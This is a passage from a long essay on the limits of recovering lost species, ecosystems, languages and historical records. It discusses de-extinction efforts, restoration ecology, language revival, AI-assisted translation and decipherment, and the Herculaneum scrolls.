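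AI may help to place or guess such pieces. *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo* (Kluger, 2026) reports that Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, is using AI to fill gaps in the dodo's DNA, and that living dodos are likely in the early 2030s. The AI learns how DNA shapes the bodies of living birds, then looks for the genetic switches behind the dodo's unusual anatomy. This should work better for traits dodos shared with other birds than for traits unique to them. Researchers could estimate how often the method is wrong by hiding part of a living bird's genome and checking the predictions, but they still wouldn't know which of its guesses about the dodo were wrong.

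### Twenty edits to a gray wolf

Even with a complete DNA sequence, scientists still have to get it into a living cell. When no cells of the extinct species survive, they start with cells from a relative and change their DNA. Colossal did this for the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago, and announced three pups in April 2025.

*The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (Kluger, 2026) describes how the team compared dire wolf DNA from a tooth and an ear bone with the gray wolf's. They then made 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolf cells, moved the edited nuclei into dog eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, and implanted the embryos in dogs. Only 15 of the edits copied dire wolf variants (Scientific American, *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story*). To give the pups white coats, the team used one of the other edits, which relied on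 a mechanism known from domestic dogs, because a dire wolf gene for pale fur can make gray wolves blind and deaf (The Wildlife Society, *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*).

Colossal says that the dire wolf and the gray wolf share 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of 2.4 billion bases, that leaves about 12 million differences, and the company left nearly all of them unedited. The Christmas Island rat would need even more work, since Lin and colleagues counted 64 million differences between it and the black rat. A laboratory that could make a thousand edits at a time would need 64,000 rounds. Writing the whole genome from scratch would probably be easier, but nobody can yet do that for a mammal.

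Whether the pups count as dire wolves depends partly on how a species is defined. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, used a definition based on appearance, while most scientists ask whether animals can interbreed. Experts on wild dogs at the International Union for Conservation of Nature wouldn't accept the claim even on the basis of appearance, because they found no evidence that the pups differed physically from gray wolves. They also declined to call the pups proxies for dire wolves. Colossal uses the term "proxy dire wolves" in *IUCN SSC Alignment*, where it argues that the project follows the union's guidelines.

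Davinack and Daniels (2026) argue in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* that a species is a line of descent. Dire wolves separated from the ancestors of gray wolves about 5.7 million years ago, and no edit can make the pups descendants of dire wolves. On this view, even a perfect synthetic genome would not continue the species. Davinack and Daniels accept that an edited animal might fill a lost species' role in an ecosystem, which may satisfy someone who only wants a large predator on the plains. But 20 edits are too few for someone who wants dire wolves, whichever definition of a species they use.

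Progress may be slower than the announcements suggest. In 2021 Colossal planned to have a mammoth calf by 2028, but it now hopes for one in the early 2030s. Its estimate of how many elephant genes it must edit has risen from about 60 to about 150. A delay of a few years hardly matters to someone planning for 2500, though. By then people may be able to write any genome they can read, so how well a species was recorded will matter more than how hard its genome is to edit.

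### Clones from a freezer

Davinack and Daniels treat cloning from preserved cells as a different case, because the cells come from the species itself. Frozen cells also contain the whole genome, so there are no gaps to fill.

The last bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, was a female called Celia who died in 2000. Biologists had frozen some of her skin cells the year before. Spanish researchers put nuclei from these cells into goat eggs and implanted the embryos in 57 surrogates. Seven became pregnant, and in 2003 one gave birth to a live bucardo, which died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. It is the only animal anyone has cloned from an extinct subspecies. Even a healthy clone would have been a copy of Celia, with no male bucardo to breed with.

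Cloning has gone better for the black-footed ferret, a North American species that still exists. All ferrets in the breeding programme descended from seven animals. San Diego's Frozen Zoo had kept cells from Willa, a ferret who died in 1988 without living descendants and had many genetic variants that the others lacked. A clone called Elizabeth Ann was born in 2020 but couldn't breed. Two more followed in 2023, and one of them, Antonia, had kits in 2024. Two of the kits survived, adding genetic variety to the living population.

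The ferret project could use domestic ferrets as surrogates and place the kits with others of their species. Mammoth embryos would need nearly two years in an elephant's womb or an artificial one. Birds are harder to clone because their eggs are mostly yolk, so researchers instead try to take an embryo of another species and add cells that will become eggs and sperm.

### Fifty founders

Cloning one animal, even a thousand times, can't reproduce the genetic variety of a natural population. A new population founded by N unrelated animals starts with, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the original variety, measured as the chance that two copies of a gene differ. The founders are more likely to lack rare variants. If 1% of gene copies in the wild have a certain variant, the chance that at least one founder carries it is 1 − 0.99^(2N).

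| Founders | Share of variety they carry | Chance of including a 1% variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 63% |

A few animals are enough to preserve most of a species' common genetic variants, but not the rare ones that might help some animals survive a new disease. Small populations also keep losing genetic variety with each generation, and inbreeding has caused health and fertility problems in the Florida panther.

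Colossal is a long way from a breeding population of its "dire wolves". National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) reports two new pups, announced on 1 December, which bring the total to five. The five carry DNA from only two gray wolves, both male, and the one pup that looks female is infertile. Colossal's Matt James calls 50 founders the "gold standard", though some captive breeding programmes have used 10 or 12. Black-footed ferrets have survived with seven, so 50 isn't a strict minimum.

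Adding more gray wolf founders would give the pack only gray wolf genetic variation. The two fossils preserve very little of the variation dire wolves had. Biologists could still sample 50 or 500 animals from a species that disappears this century, if they do so before its population shrinks.

### A friarbird's song from a honeyeater

Some of what an animal needs isn't in its genome. A koala mother feeds her joey special droppings containing the microbes it needs to digest eucalyptus leaves. A cloned koala could get these microbes from another koala, but if there were no others, someone would need to have frozen the microbes too.

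Animals also pass on some behaviour through learning. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, once travelled in flocks of hundreds. Perhaps 200 to 400 birds remain, scattered over 300,000 square kilometres. Fathers don't sing while raising chicks, so young males have to learn to sing from other adult males, and many now have trouble finding one.

In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) classified the songs of 146 wild males seen between 2015 and 2019. Eighteen males, or 12%, sang only the songs of other species, such as the noisy friarbird and the pied currawong. In all, 27% of males sang songs that differed from the norm for their region. Seven ornithologists who heard a sample of the songs without being told where they came from agreed with the classification 89% of the time.

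Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate, and those with mates were less likely to nest. The review *Conserving avian vocal culture* points out that these males tend to live where females are scarce, so their songs may not be the whole cause.

The population has partly adapted. In *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*, Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024) found that 5–10% of males in the Blue Mountains sang a shortened song before 2020, and 50–75% have sung it each year since. Males that sing it have also become more successful at finding mates, so a species can recover from losing a tradition even if the tradition doesn't return.

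Keepers separated young captive honeyeaters from adults, and the young birds learned only a simplified babble. According to *Animal culture*, people have recently had some success in teaching captive birds to sing properly. The teachers had recordings and living wild males to work from. People have also used small aircraft to lead young whooping cranes along a migration route, which was possible only because somebody knew the route. Nobody has checked whether young darters learn anything from older ones.

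### Restored wetlands and regrown forests

The new animals would then need somewhere to live. People have been restoring damaged ecosystems for decades, so there is much more evidence about this step than about reviving species, but most of it is mixed.

*Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of 621 wetland sites around the world. Even a century after restoration, measures of plant and animal communities, such as numbers and diversity, were on average 26% lower than in comparable intact wetlands. Measures of processes such as soil carbon storage were 23% lower. Large wetlands and those in warm climates recovered faster.

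In 2017 Moreno-Mateos and another team estimated how much ecosystems lack while they recover, which they called the recovery debt. Across 3,035 plots, recovering ecosystems averaged 46–51% fewer organisms and 27–33% less species diversity than intact ones over the recovery period. Even an ecosystem that eventually recovers completely is therefore poorer until then.

Later results are similar. Joe Atkinson and colleagues (2022) combined 83 studies of restoration on land and found that it raised biodiversity by about 20% compared with leaving sites degraded. Biodiversity at restored sites was still 13% lower than at intact ones and varied more from place to place. Holly Jones and colleagues (2018) reviewed 400 studies and found that, on average, ecosystems recovered no more completely with active restoration than when people ended the damage and left them alone. But people may restore the worst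 sites and leave the easier ones to recover alone, which would make restoration look less effective than it is.

A count of species also doesn't show which ones have returned. Danaë Rozendaal and colleagues (2019) studied forests regrowing on abandoned farmland in Latin America. After 20 years, these forests had about 80% as many tree species as old forests, but their mix of species had recovered only 34%. Rozendaal's team estimated that the number of species would recover in about five decades and the mix in centuries.

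At those rates, a forest replanted in 2500 might look much like the old one by 3000. But nearly all of these sites had living ecosystems nearby, so insects arrived on their own and birds brought seeds. If an industrial explosion cleared a whole region, restorers would have to supply every species, including fungi and soil animals that nobody has named. The climate, diseases and competitors would have changed too. The review *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* describes gene banks as snapshots, because living species keep evolving after their samples are frozen.

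### A tenth of one per cent

Biologists have named about 1.7 or 1.8 million species of animals, plants, fungi and protists (mostly single-celled organisms). *The Earth BioGenome Project Phase II* (Blaxter, Lewin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10 million or more are still unnamed, well above the IPBES estimate of about 8 million species in total. The Earth BioGenome Project is a network of laboratories that aims to sequence every named species. By late 2024, 3,465 genomes that met its quality standard were public. The project now has close to 10,000 (Earth BioGenome Project, *Creating a new foundation for biology*), about 0.6% of named species and roughly 0.1% of all species.

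None of these genomes are from bacteria. A reference genome usually comes from one individual, so a future biologist couldn't use it to learn how others of the species differed. Cloning would also require a cell, which a genome sequence doesn't provide.

Banks of living material hold many species from some groups and hardly any from others. The Millennium Seed Bank in England has seeds from about 40,000 wild plant species, about one in nine. The Svalbard vault in Norway stores more than a million samples, mostly of crops. Seeds can last a long time, and in 2005 researchers in Israel grew a date palm from one about 2,000 years old. However, ordinary seed banks dry their seeds before freezing them, which kills acorns and many other large seeds. By one estimate, this rules out about 36% of critically endangered plants. Some of these can survive in liquid nitrogen as embryos or shoot tips, but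 each species needs its own method.

The Frozen Zoo in San Diego has living cells from about 1,300 species and subspecies, mainly vertebrates. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service has partnered with Colossal to preserve the DNA of endangered species. The country protects 2,300 such species, which don't yet include the Birmingham darter.

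Records of whole ecosystems are even poorer. Scientists and volunteers have been trying since 1998 to list every species in Great Smoky Mountains National Park, in the eastern United States. They have found more than 20,000, about a thousand of them new to science, and have not finished. A list also leaves out how many of each species there are, what they eat and which species depend on each other.

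### What better tools could and couldn't fix

Anyone planning to rebuild a species or ecosystem later can reasonably expect better tools, but not tools that can recover information missing from every sample, recording and living relative.

| Step | Better tools might | Nobody could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Put short pieces of DNA in the right place | DNA that no specimen still has |
| Cell, egg and womb | Write whole genomes and grow embryos without a mother | What an egg of the species contained besides DNA, if no one studied or froze one |
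| Variety | Give each new animal a different mix of recorded variants | Variants carried only by animals that no one sampled |
| Microbes | Grow species that now die in the laboratory | Microbes that died with their last hosts |
| Behavior | Teach young animals with robots and recordings | Songs and routes that no one recorded |
| Ecosystem | Breed and release thousands of species together | Which species lived there, and how they interacted |

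AI systems could fill some gaps in the last column with good guesses. They might design a set of microbes that lets a koala digest eucalyptus, or a community of creek species that stays stable for centuries. That may be enough for people in 2500 who only want a koala that thrives or a creek full of life, but anyone who wants to know what the original was like will have no way to check the guess.

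### The price of a better record

Blaxter and colleagues estimate that producing a reference genome for each of 1.67 million named species would cost $3.9 billion over ten years, including $950 million for collecting, identifying and storing specimens. They expect the cost per genome to fall from $26,500 in the first phase to $1,900 in the last.

This would be only part of a good record. The other figures in the table come from multiplying numbers of species by guessed prices, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

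| What people would record | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One genome from every named species | Blaxter and colleagues' budget | $3.9 billion |
| DNA from 49 more individuals of each of the 48,646 species that the Red List classes as threatened | $1,000 each | $2.4 billion |
| Living cells from ten animals of each of about 11,000 threatened vertebrates | $10,000 an animal | $1.1 billion |
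| One genome from each of 10 million unnamed species | $10,000 each | $100 billion |

The first three rows add up to $7.4 billion, about half the budget of Project Marvel, the data centre beside the darter's creek. The last row is much larger because somebody has to find the species first. In the Earth BioGenome Project's *Funding and Sustainability*, the project's chair, Harris Lewin, calls collecting and identifying specimens the true bottleneck. An expedition to the deep sea or a remote mountain can cost far more than the sequencing. Some named species have not been seen for decades, and Blaxter and colleagues expect many rare ones to be impossible to collect in practice.

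Money also can't make up for lost time. The project's next phase requires more than 3,000 genomes a month, while its members produced about 50 a month in 2023. AI and robots could speed up the laboratory work, but about half of all species are so small that one specimen yields less than a billionth of a gram of DNA, too little for many current methods. If the whole programme took its planned ten years and industry doubled every year, industry would be about a thousand times larger by the end, so the most useful samples would come from places where builders plan to start first.

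A good record is so cheap that developers might offer one instead of protection. At the prices above, and with $6,100 for a reference genome, sequencing one darter thoroughly and sampling 49 others would cost about $55,000. Other land for Project Marvel would cost about $140 million. A planner who treated the two as equivalent would choose the record, even though no one has ever used such a record to bring a species back to the wild.

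## Whether languages, cultures and historical records can be recovered

People have had more success reviving languages than extinct species, and have used records to bring back some languages that had gone a century or more without a speaker. How often people can do this again depends on how many languages lose their last speakers, and on what someone writes down or records before that happens.

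### Fifteen hundred languages by 2100

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues collected data on 6,511 languages, more than 90% of all spoken ones, and tested 51 factors that might explain why some are in more danger than others (*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, 2021). They counted 37% of the languages as endangered because these were losing first-language speakers or had none left.

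Five factors predicted language endangerment in every part of the world. A language is more at risk if it has few first-language speakers, if its neighbours are at risk too, if the area has many roads, and if people in the country spend more years at school. More surprisingly, languages that border on many others are safer. People can learn their neighbours' languages without giving up their own, so contact in itself doesn't seem to be the threat. Bromham and colleagues suspect that roads matter because they connect remote villages with towns where people use a more widely spoken language for work and government.

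These are correlations, and the model explains only 34% of the variation. It has no data on massacres or on schools that punished children for speaking their own language, and its schooling figures are national averages. But every mine needs a road, so if roads do contribute to language endangerment, an industrial explosion would put languages at risk far beyond the industrial sites themselves.

The forecast relies mainly on speakers' ages, because once children have stopped learning a language, researchers can estimate when its last speaker will die. Without intervention, Bromham and colleagues expect the rate of loss to at least triple within 40 years, and at least 1,500 languages to no longer be spoken by 2100. The forecast is cautious because it assumes that every language children now learn reliably will stay safe. But losses could be lower than forecast if communities start teaching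 their languages to children again.

Newer counts show a similar danger. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) reports that Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages, lists 3,193 of 7,159 languages as endangered. Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* estimates that about four languages disappear each year. At that rate, about 300 more would be lost by 2100, but losses will probably speed up because many endangered languages have no young speakers, so their last speakers will die within the same few decades.

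The total also depends on what counts as a living language. The Ethnologue data in Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) include languages that nobody speaks as a first language, as long as a community still identifies with them. Hupa could stay on such a list indefinitely after its last fluent speaker died, so a planner who watched only the total might not notice the death.

### What a grammar leaves out

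About a third of the 1,500 languages have little or no documentation. Linguists usually try to produce a dictionary, a grammar and a collection of recordings with translations. Each covers some of what the others leave out.

| Record | What it keeps | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Words and their main meanings | Rare words, and which of two similar words would sound rude |
| Grammar | The sounds, and rules for building words and sentences | Rules that the linguist never noticed |
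| Translated recordings | Pronunciation, rhythm and stories | Quarrels, jokes and prayers that nobody recorded |
| Untranslated recordings | The sound of the language | Most of the meaning, if no speaker is left to explain it |

People speak at roughly 9,000 words an hour. A word that occurs once per million words of ordinary speech has about a 9% chance of appearing in ten hours of recordings, and about a 59% chance in 100 hours. A child growing up among speakers hears several million words a year and will almost certainly hear the word. Linguists can find more rare words by asking speakers about birds, tools or illnesses, but only if they know what to ask about.

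Even a complete recording of people's words may not show what they were doing with them. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink, which involves the same movement as a twitch or a parody of a wink. Anthropologists call an account that distinguishes these a "thick description". Writing one can take years of living with people, and their way of life has to continue during that time.

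This work would cost little compared with what is spent on the growth that threatens the languages. If several years of fieldwork cost $500,000 per language, which is only a guess, recording the 500 or so least documented languages would cost $250 million, under 2% of the budget of the data centre near the darter's creek. Supporting the speakers would cost more, and government spending on that varies widely. According to Scimex's *1,500 endangered languages at high risk*, Australia spent $20.89 a year on languages for each Indigenous person, while New Zealand spent $296.44. Children were learning only 12 of Australia's Indigenous languages.

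### Hebrew, Wampanoag and Myaamia

Hebrew is the most successfully revived language. People had stopped using it as an everyday language by about 200 CE, but Jews continued to read, pray and write letters and legal opinions in it. In the 1880s Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his wife Devora raised their son in Hebrew, and schools and settlers in Palestine later took it up. Millions of people now speak it as their first language.

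Modern Hebrew differs from the Hebrew of the Bible. Most speakers no longer distinguish several consonants that ancient speakers did, the verb system works differently, and Yiddish and other European languages have influenced its sentence structure. Some of this would have happened anyway, since English has also changed greatly in a thousand years. But the adults who first spoke the revived Hebrew already spoke other languages and carried over habits from them.

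The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had a harder task, because their language had no fluent speakers after the nineteenth century. The surviving texts included a Bible that missionaries and Native translators printed in 1663, and deeds and letters that Wampanoag people wrote. Jessie Little Doe Baird began a project to reclaim the language in 1993 and studied linguistics at MIT with Ken Hale, who had described Damin. When the documents lacked a word, project members could often work out a likely form from related languages. Baird's daughter grew up as the language's first native speaker in more than a century.

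The last native speakers of Myaamia, a language of the American Midwest, died in the mid-twentieth century. French missionaries had compiled large dictionaries around 1700, but their spelling often left out vowel length, which can change the meaning of a word. The linguist David Costa used later notes and related languages to work out much of what was missing. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe, learned Myaamia from such records and raised children who spoke it.

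The Wampanoag and the Miami each got back a language that parents could use with their children, but not the everyday speech that nobody had written down. Scripture and land deeds are a poor guide to how people teased each other, so the new speakers had to invent some of that or borrow it from English. Both communities may reasonably regard the result as their own language revived, but a scholar in 2500 studying how people spoke in 1650 would have to treat it as partly a reconstruction.

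All three revivals also had people who wanted the language for themselves and their children, which no archive provides. Hebrew had by far the most such people and the most writing.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

AI may be able to do much of the work that took Costa and Baird years. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia and hardly any presence online. They gave the models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The best models scored about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a correct translation. A person who had studied the same material scored 52 translating into English and 57 into Kalamang. A year later, Google reported that its model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, performed almost as well as that person.

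In work presented in 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences, and that its grammatical explanations added little. Newer models may make better use of explanations, but for now field linguists have a good reason to collect as many translated sentences as they can.

In November 2025 Meta released software that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, including 500 that no software had transcribed before. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78% of the languages it covers. Transcribing an hour of recordings by hand can take a linguist dozens of hours, so many archives hold tapes that nobody has transcribed.

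AI can also read old handwriting. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes a system that researchers trained to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris, a task that would have taken several decades by hand. It recognises between 88% and 94% of characters. If errors fall at random, a quarter to a half of all five-letter words would contain at least one. Latin scholars can correct most of these from context, but if a language has no living speakers and only one dictionary, people reviving it might learn a misspelt word without knowing it was wrong.

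The Kalamang tests worked because a linguist, Eline Visser, had spent years learning from speakers, and because the researchers had correct translations to check the model's output against. Once the last speaker has died, a model could still produce fluent sentences, but nobody could say which of them a speaker would have found wrong.

### When the big languages work better

The same technology may lead more people to give up small languages. English dominates the data AI systems learn from, and Schmer-Galunder argues that this spreads the viewpoint of English speakers along with their language. If an assistant answers better in Indonesian than in Kalamang, a teenager who speaks both has one more reason to use Indonesian.

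Bad machine-generated text can also do harm. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. He had found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic wrote nearly all its articles, many with machine translation. Wehr asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Developers looking for Greenlandic text to train later AI systems would also find text like this.

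Knowledge can be lost in the same way as words. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of AI. If farmers ask a chatbot when to plant, their children may never learn which flowers their grandparents took as a sign to start planting. The paper is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it identifies this risk but does not measure it.

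The findings on schooling are a rough guide to how AI tutors might affect languages. Languages tend to be more endangered where people spend more years at school, perhaps because most schools teach in a national language. An AI tutor that every child used for hours a day could endanger them much more, but it could also teach in Kalamang, which no school system would pay for. Bromham and colleagues found no benefit from merely having a policy that supports minority-language education, so giving children the option of a tutor in a minority language is probably not enough to protect it.

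It also helps if speakers control the technology. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking people to read sentences aloud. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and kept them from larger companies. But Māori has far more speakers than most endangered languages, and a community of 40 would need outside help.

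### A rock shelter, a museum and a web page

Records and historical sites disappear for different reasons, and often much faster. People had used one of the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge for at least 46,000 years. Archaeologists learned how important it was only in 2014, a year after the state government had given Rio Tinto permission to destroy it. They recovered about 7,000 objects, including a 4,000-year-old plait of human hair whose DNA linked it to today's Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. Rio Tinto blasted the site in 2020, gaining access to about eight million tonnes of iron ore worth some A$135 million. The company told a parliamentary inquiry that three of the four mine plans it had considered would have avoided the shelters.

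The dig saved a good deal of information, but only the kinds archaeologists knew to look for in 2014. Three years later, researchers showed they could recover ancient human DNA from cave soil that contained no bones. DNA decays quickly in hot ground, so there may have been none to find at Juukan. Archaeologists have since worked in the rubble with the traditional owners, but they can no longer apply new methods to the undisturbed shelter.

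In September 2018, an accidental fire burned through the main building of Brazil's National Museum in Rio de Janeiro and destroyed most of the museum's collection of about 20 million items. Investigators traced the fire to an air conditioner. Linguists reported the loss of recordings dating back to 1958, including songs in languages with no native speakers left. Staff later found much of the skull of Luzia, one of the oldest human skeletons from the Americas, in pieces in the ashes. Burned magnetic tape can't be pieced back together, so the songs survive only where someone had kept a copy elsewhere.

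Digital records are easier to copy than physical ones, but they can also be lost. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. At a steady rate, that would halve the number of surviving pages every 14 or 15 years. The actual rate is uneven, and 8% of pages from 2023 were already inaccessible by October 2023. In 2019 Myspace admitted that, while moving files to new servers, it had lost the music users had uploaded over more than a decade, possibly 50 million songs.

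Pew drew its sample from the archives of Common Crawl, which regularly copies part of the web, so Common Crawl may still have copies of those pages. Nobody knows how many pages disappeared before anyone copied them. A few organisations keep most of the copies, and if one of them failed during the accumulation period, people in 2500 might know less about ordinary life in 2010 than about ordinary life in 1910.

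### Why some ciphers stay unsolved

AI keeps getting better at reading records like these, as long as they survive. In autumn 2026 the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

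Tomokiyo thought some of the rest could stay unsolved for years, because too little related material exists. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much is enough. Suppose a writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with a symbol. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this. English follows patterns, so each letter of the message rules out most of the wrong keys and leaves about a ninth of them. The length at which only one key should remain is

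log(4 × 10²⁶) / log(9.2) ≈ 28 letters.

When a text is shorter than Shannon's limit, different messages can fit it equally well. Ten different symbols in a row could stand for "background" or "blacksmith", and even a perfect codebreaker couldn't tell which without some other clue. Better AI helps people decipher texts closer to this limit, but they need more evidence to decipher shorter ones.

Other losses have similar limits, though they can't be calculated as precisely. An AI system could construct a plausible version of the language of the man at Tanaru from features that other languages share. But Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) warns that today's languages are a biased sample. It describes a model in which the number of languages peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago. KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* puts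 that peak at 30,000 to more than 75,000. Languages that spread with expanding populations were more likely to survive, so a feature may be common today because of conquest. The model depends on assumptions about how many people shared a language, but if it is even roughly right, guesses based on surviving languages would be least reliable for small, isolated peoples.

### Keep the scroll as well as the scan

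The eruption that buried Herculaneum in 79 CE charred a library of papyrus scrolls. Reading one used to require opening it by hand, which damaged or destroyed it. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first complete reading of a scroll that is still rolled up. The researchers scanned it with powerful X-rays, traced the papyrus through the scan, flattened it on a computer and used machine learning to find the ink. The model processed only tiny patches and was not trained on letters or words, which made it less likely to invent plausible Greek.

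The scroll contains a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026), people tried to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s, and destroyed its outer layers. About 860 square centimetres of writing surface remain, which is 3–5% of the original if the scroll was once of average length. AI read nearly everything on that surface but could not recover the text that was lost.

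People had some reason to open scrolls. They could not know when a better method would arrive, and opening them gave scholars two centuries with philosophical works that would otherwise have stayed unread. But leaving scrolls unopened kept far more for later. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that 179 unopened scrolls may be complete or nearly so, and could contain between 21,000 and 36,000 columns of text. Every work scholars have identified from the library so far is otherwise lost.

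A scan can also become outdated, and a better one can be made only if the original survives. In 2023, researchers read part of another scroll from a scan with a resolution of 7.9 thousandths of a millimetre. A new scan at 2.4 thousandths records about 36 times as many points in the same space and makes ink that had been hard to detect directly visible. It confirmed the earlier reading, and Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports that the team has unwrapped about 140 columns of this scroll.

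A poor copy is sometimes enough to recover a text. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that Church gave the model a single blurry scan of a reproduction in a 1969 journal. Decoding a letter requires knowing its symbols and their order, which even a bad photograph can show. But people making a copy have to decide what matters. In 1229 a scribe finished a prayer book on parchment from which someone had scraped the works of Archimedes. A careful copy of the prayers would have left out the only known Greek text of his *Method*, which scholars later read using special lighting and X-rays.

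The same book shows why copies matter too. A Danish scholar had it photographed in 1906. Since then, mould has damaged it, a forger has painted over some pages, and a few leaves have disappeared. The old photographs are therefore now the best evidence for parts of Archimedes' text.

An AI system that scanned a museum in perfect detail by today's standards and then recycled the building would destroy things that its owners don't yet know how to look for. It would be safer to keep the original, store copies in several distant places, and avoid methods of study that destroy the object. Archaeologists already leave part of many sites unexcavated for this reason. This takes some space and money, but a sealed scroll needs no electricity, and most of the world's archives would fit into a few buildings the size of today's data centers.

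AI systems also need people to find and digitise the material first. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, notes that AI does best on problems whose data are already digitised and accessible. Letters that no one has scanned can rot in a damp archive while AI deciphers texts that are already online.

### When the people have scattered

A practice such as a ceremony or a way of navigating is harder to store. Schmer-Galunder recalls the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men showed loyalty to relatives and allies by betting large sums at odds that made no financial sense. People in 2500 could use a film of the fight and a list of the bets to stage a perfect copy, but the bets would mean nothing unless the people placing them had allies to support and a reputation to lose.

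People have recovered some practices after a long break. By the twentieth century, no Hawaiian knew how to navigate across the open ocean without instruments. In 1976, Mau Piailug guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti. He came from Satawal, an island in Micronesia where men still learned the skill from their elders. Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian, studied with Piailug and in a planetarium, and navigated the same route in 1980. The method he taught others is partly new, but Hawaiians use it and regard it as their own. They could recover the practice because a related tradition had survived elsewhere.

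Damin, the initiation language of Mornington Island, would be harder to recover. Someone could learn its 200 or so words from linguists' notes, but men there earned the right to use them through initiation. If no initiated man is left, nobody has the standing to say that a new speaker has earned that right. Descendants could decide to begin again on their own authority, but an outsider couldn't do that for them, even with better records.

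A language can also be recovered after its people have been scattered. The US government moved many of the Miami from Indiana to Kansas and then to what is now Oklahoma, and they lost their last native speakers several generations later. But they still had a tribal government, families who knew they were Miami, and the missionaries' dictionaries. The man at Tanaru had no people left, and nobody had recorded his language.

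Many communities are now so small that a single project could scatter them. According to the American Academy in Berlin, hundreds of languages have ten speakers or fewer. If a solar farm displaces such a community in 2040, a child who was already fluent might still be able to correct a learner's grammar in 2120, if they had kept someone to talk to. Relatives who wanted to live together again would have about 80 years to learn from people who remembered the old life. AI systems could help by finding them land and paying for the move, but only if somebody asks them to long before 2500.

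## People who die before the outcome is settled

If a solar farm displaced a six-year-old speaker of a small language in 2040, she would have to live to 466 to take part in a choice made in 2500. Without much better medicine, she and everyone alive today would die centuries before then.

Both of Goodin's forms of compensation require a living recipient. People who lose a reef or a manuscript are still alive afterwards, so others can offer them something in return. A society a thousand times richer than today's couldn't compensate the girl, even though it could give her descendants almost anything.

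Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. This is the usual reply to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist once it comes. On Nagel's view, the size of the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. A 90-year-old woman who dies this winter loses perhaps four years if medicine stays as it is, but she may lose centuries if a treatment for ageing would have arrived in the spring.

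### Sixty-three million a year

The United Nations projected 63.14 million deaths in 2025, or 172,975 a day, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025). The UN expects yearly deaths to nearly double to 122.9 million by 2100.

Excluding COVID-19 pandemic deaths, the World Health Organization attributes about three quarters of deaths to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer. Injuries, including violence and suicide, cause about 8%. Death certificates rarely name ageing as the cause, but it makes heart disease and cancer far more common at 80 than at 20. By a common estimate, ageing causes about two thirds of all deaths.

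In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). If all 8.3 billion people in the world (Statistics Times, *Demographics of World*, 2026) died at that rate, there would be about 6 million deaths a year instead of 63 million. Medicine that kept people that healthy could therefore prevent about 57 million deaths a year, or nine in ten, if it reached everyone. Existing medicine doesn't reach everyone, and Inter Press Service reports that 26 of every 1,000 babies still die in infancy, compared with about two in the safest countries.

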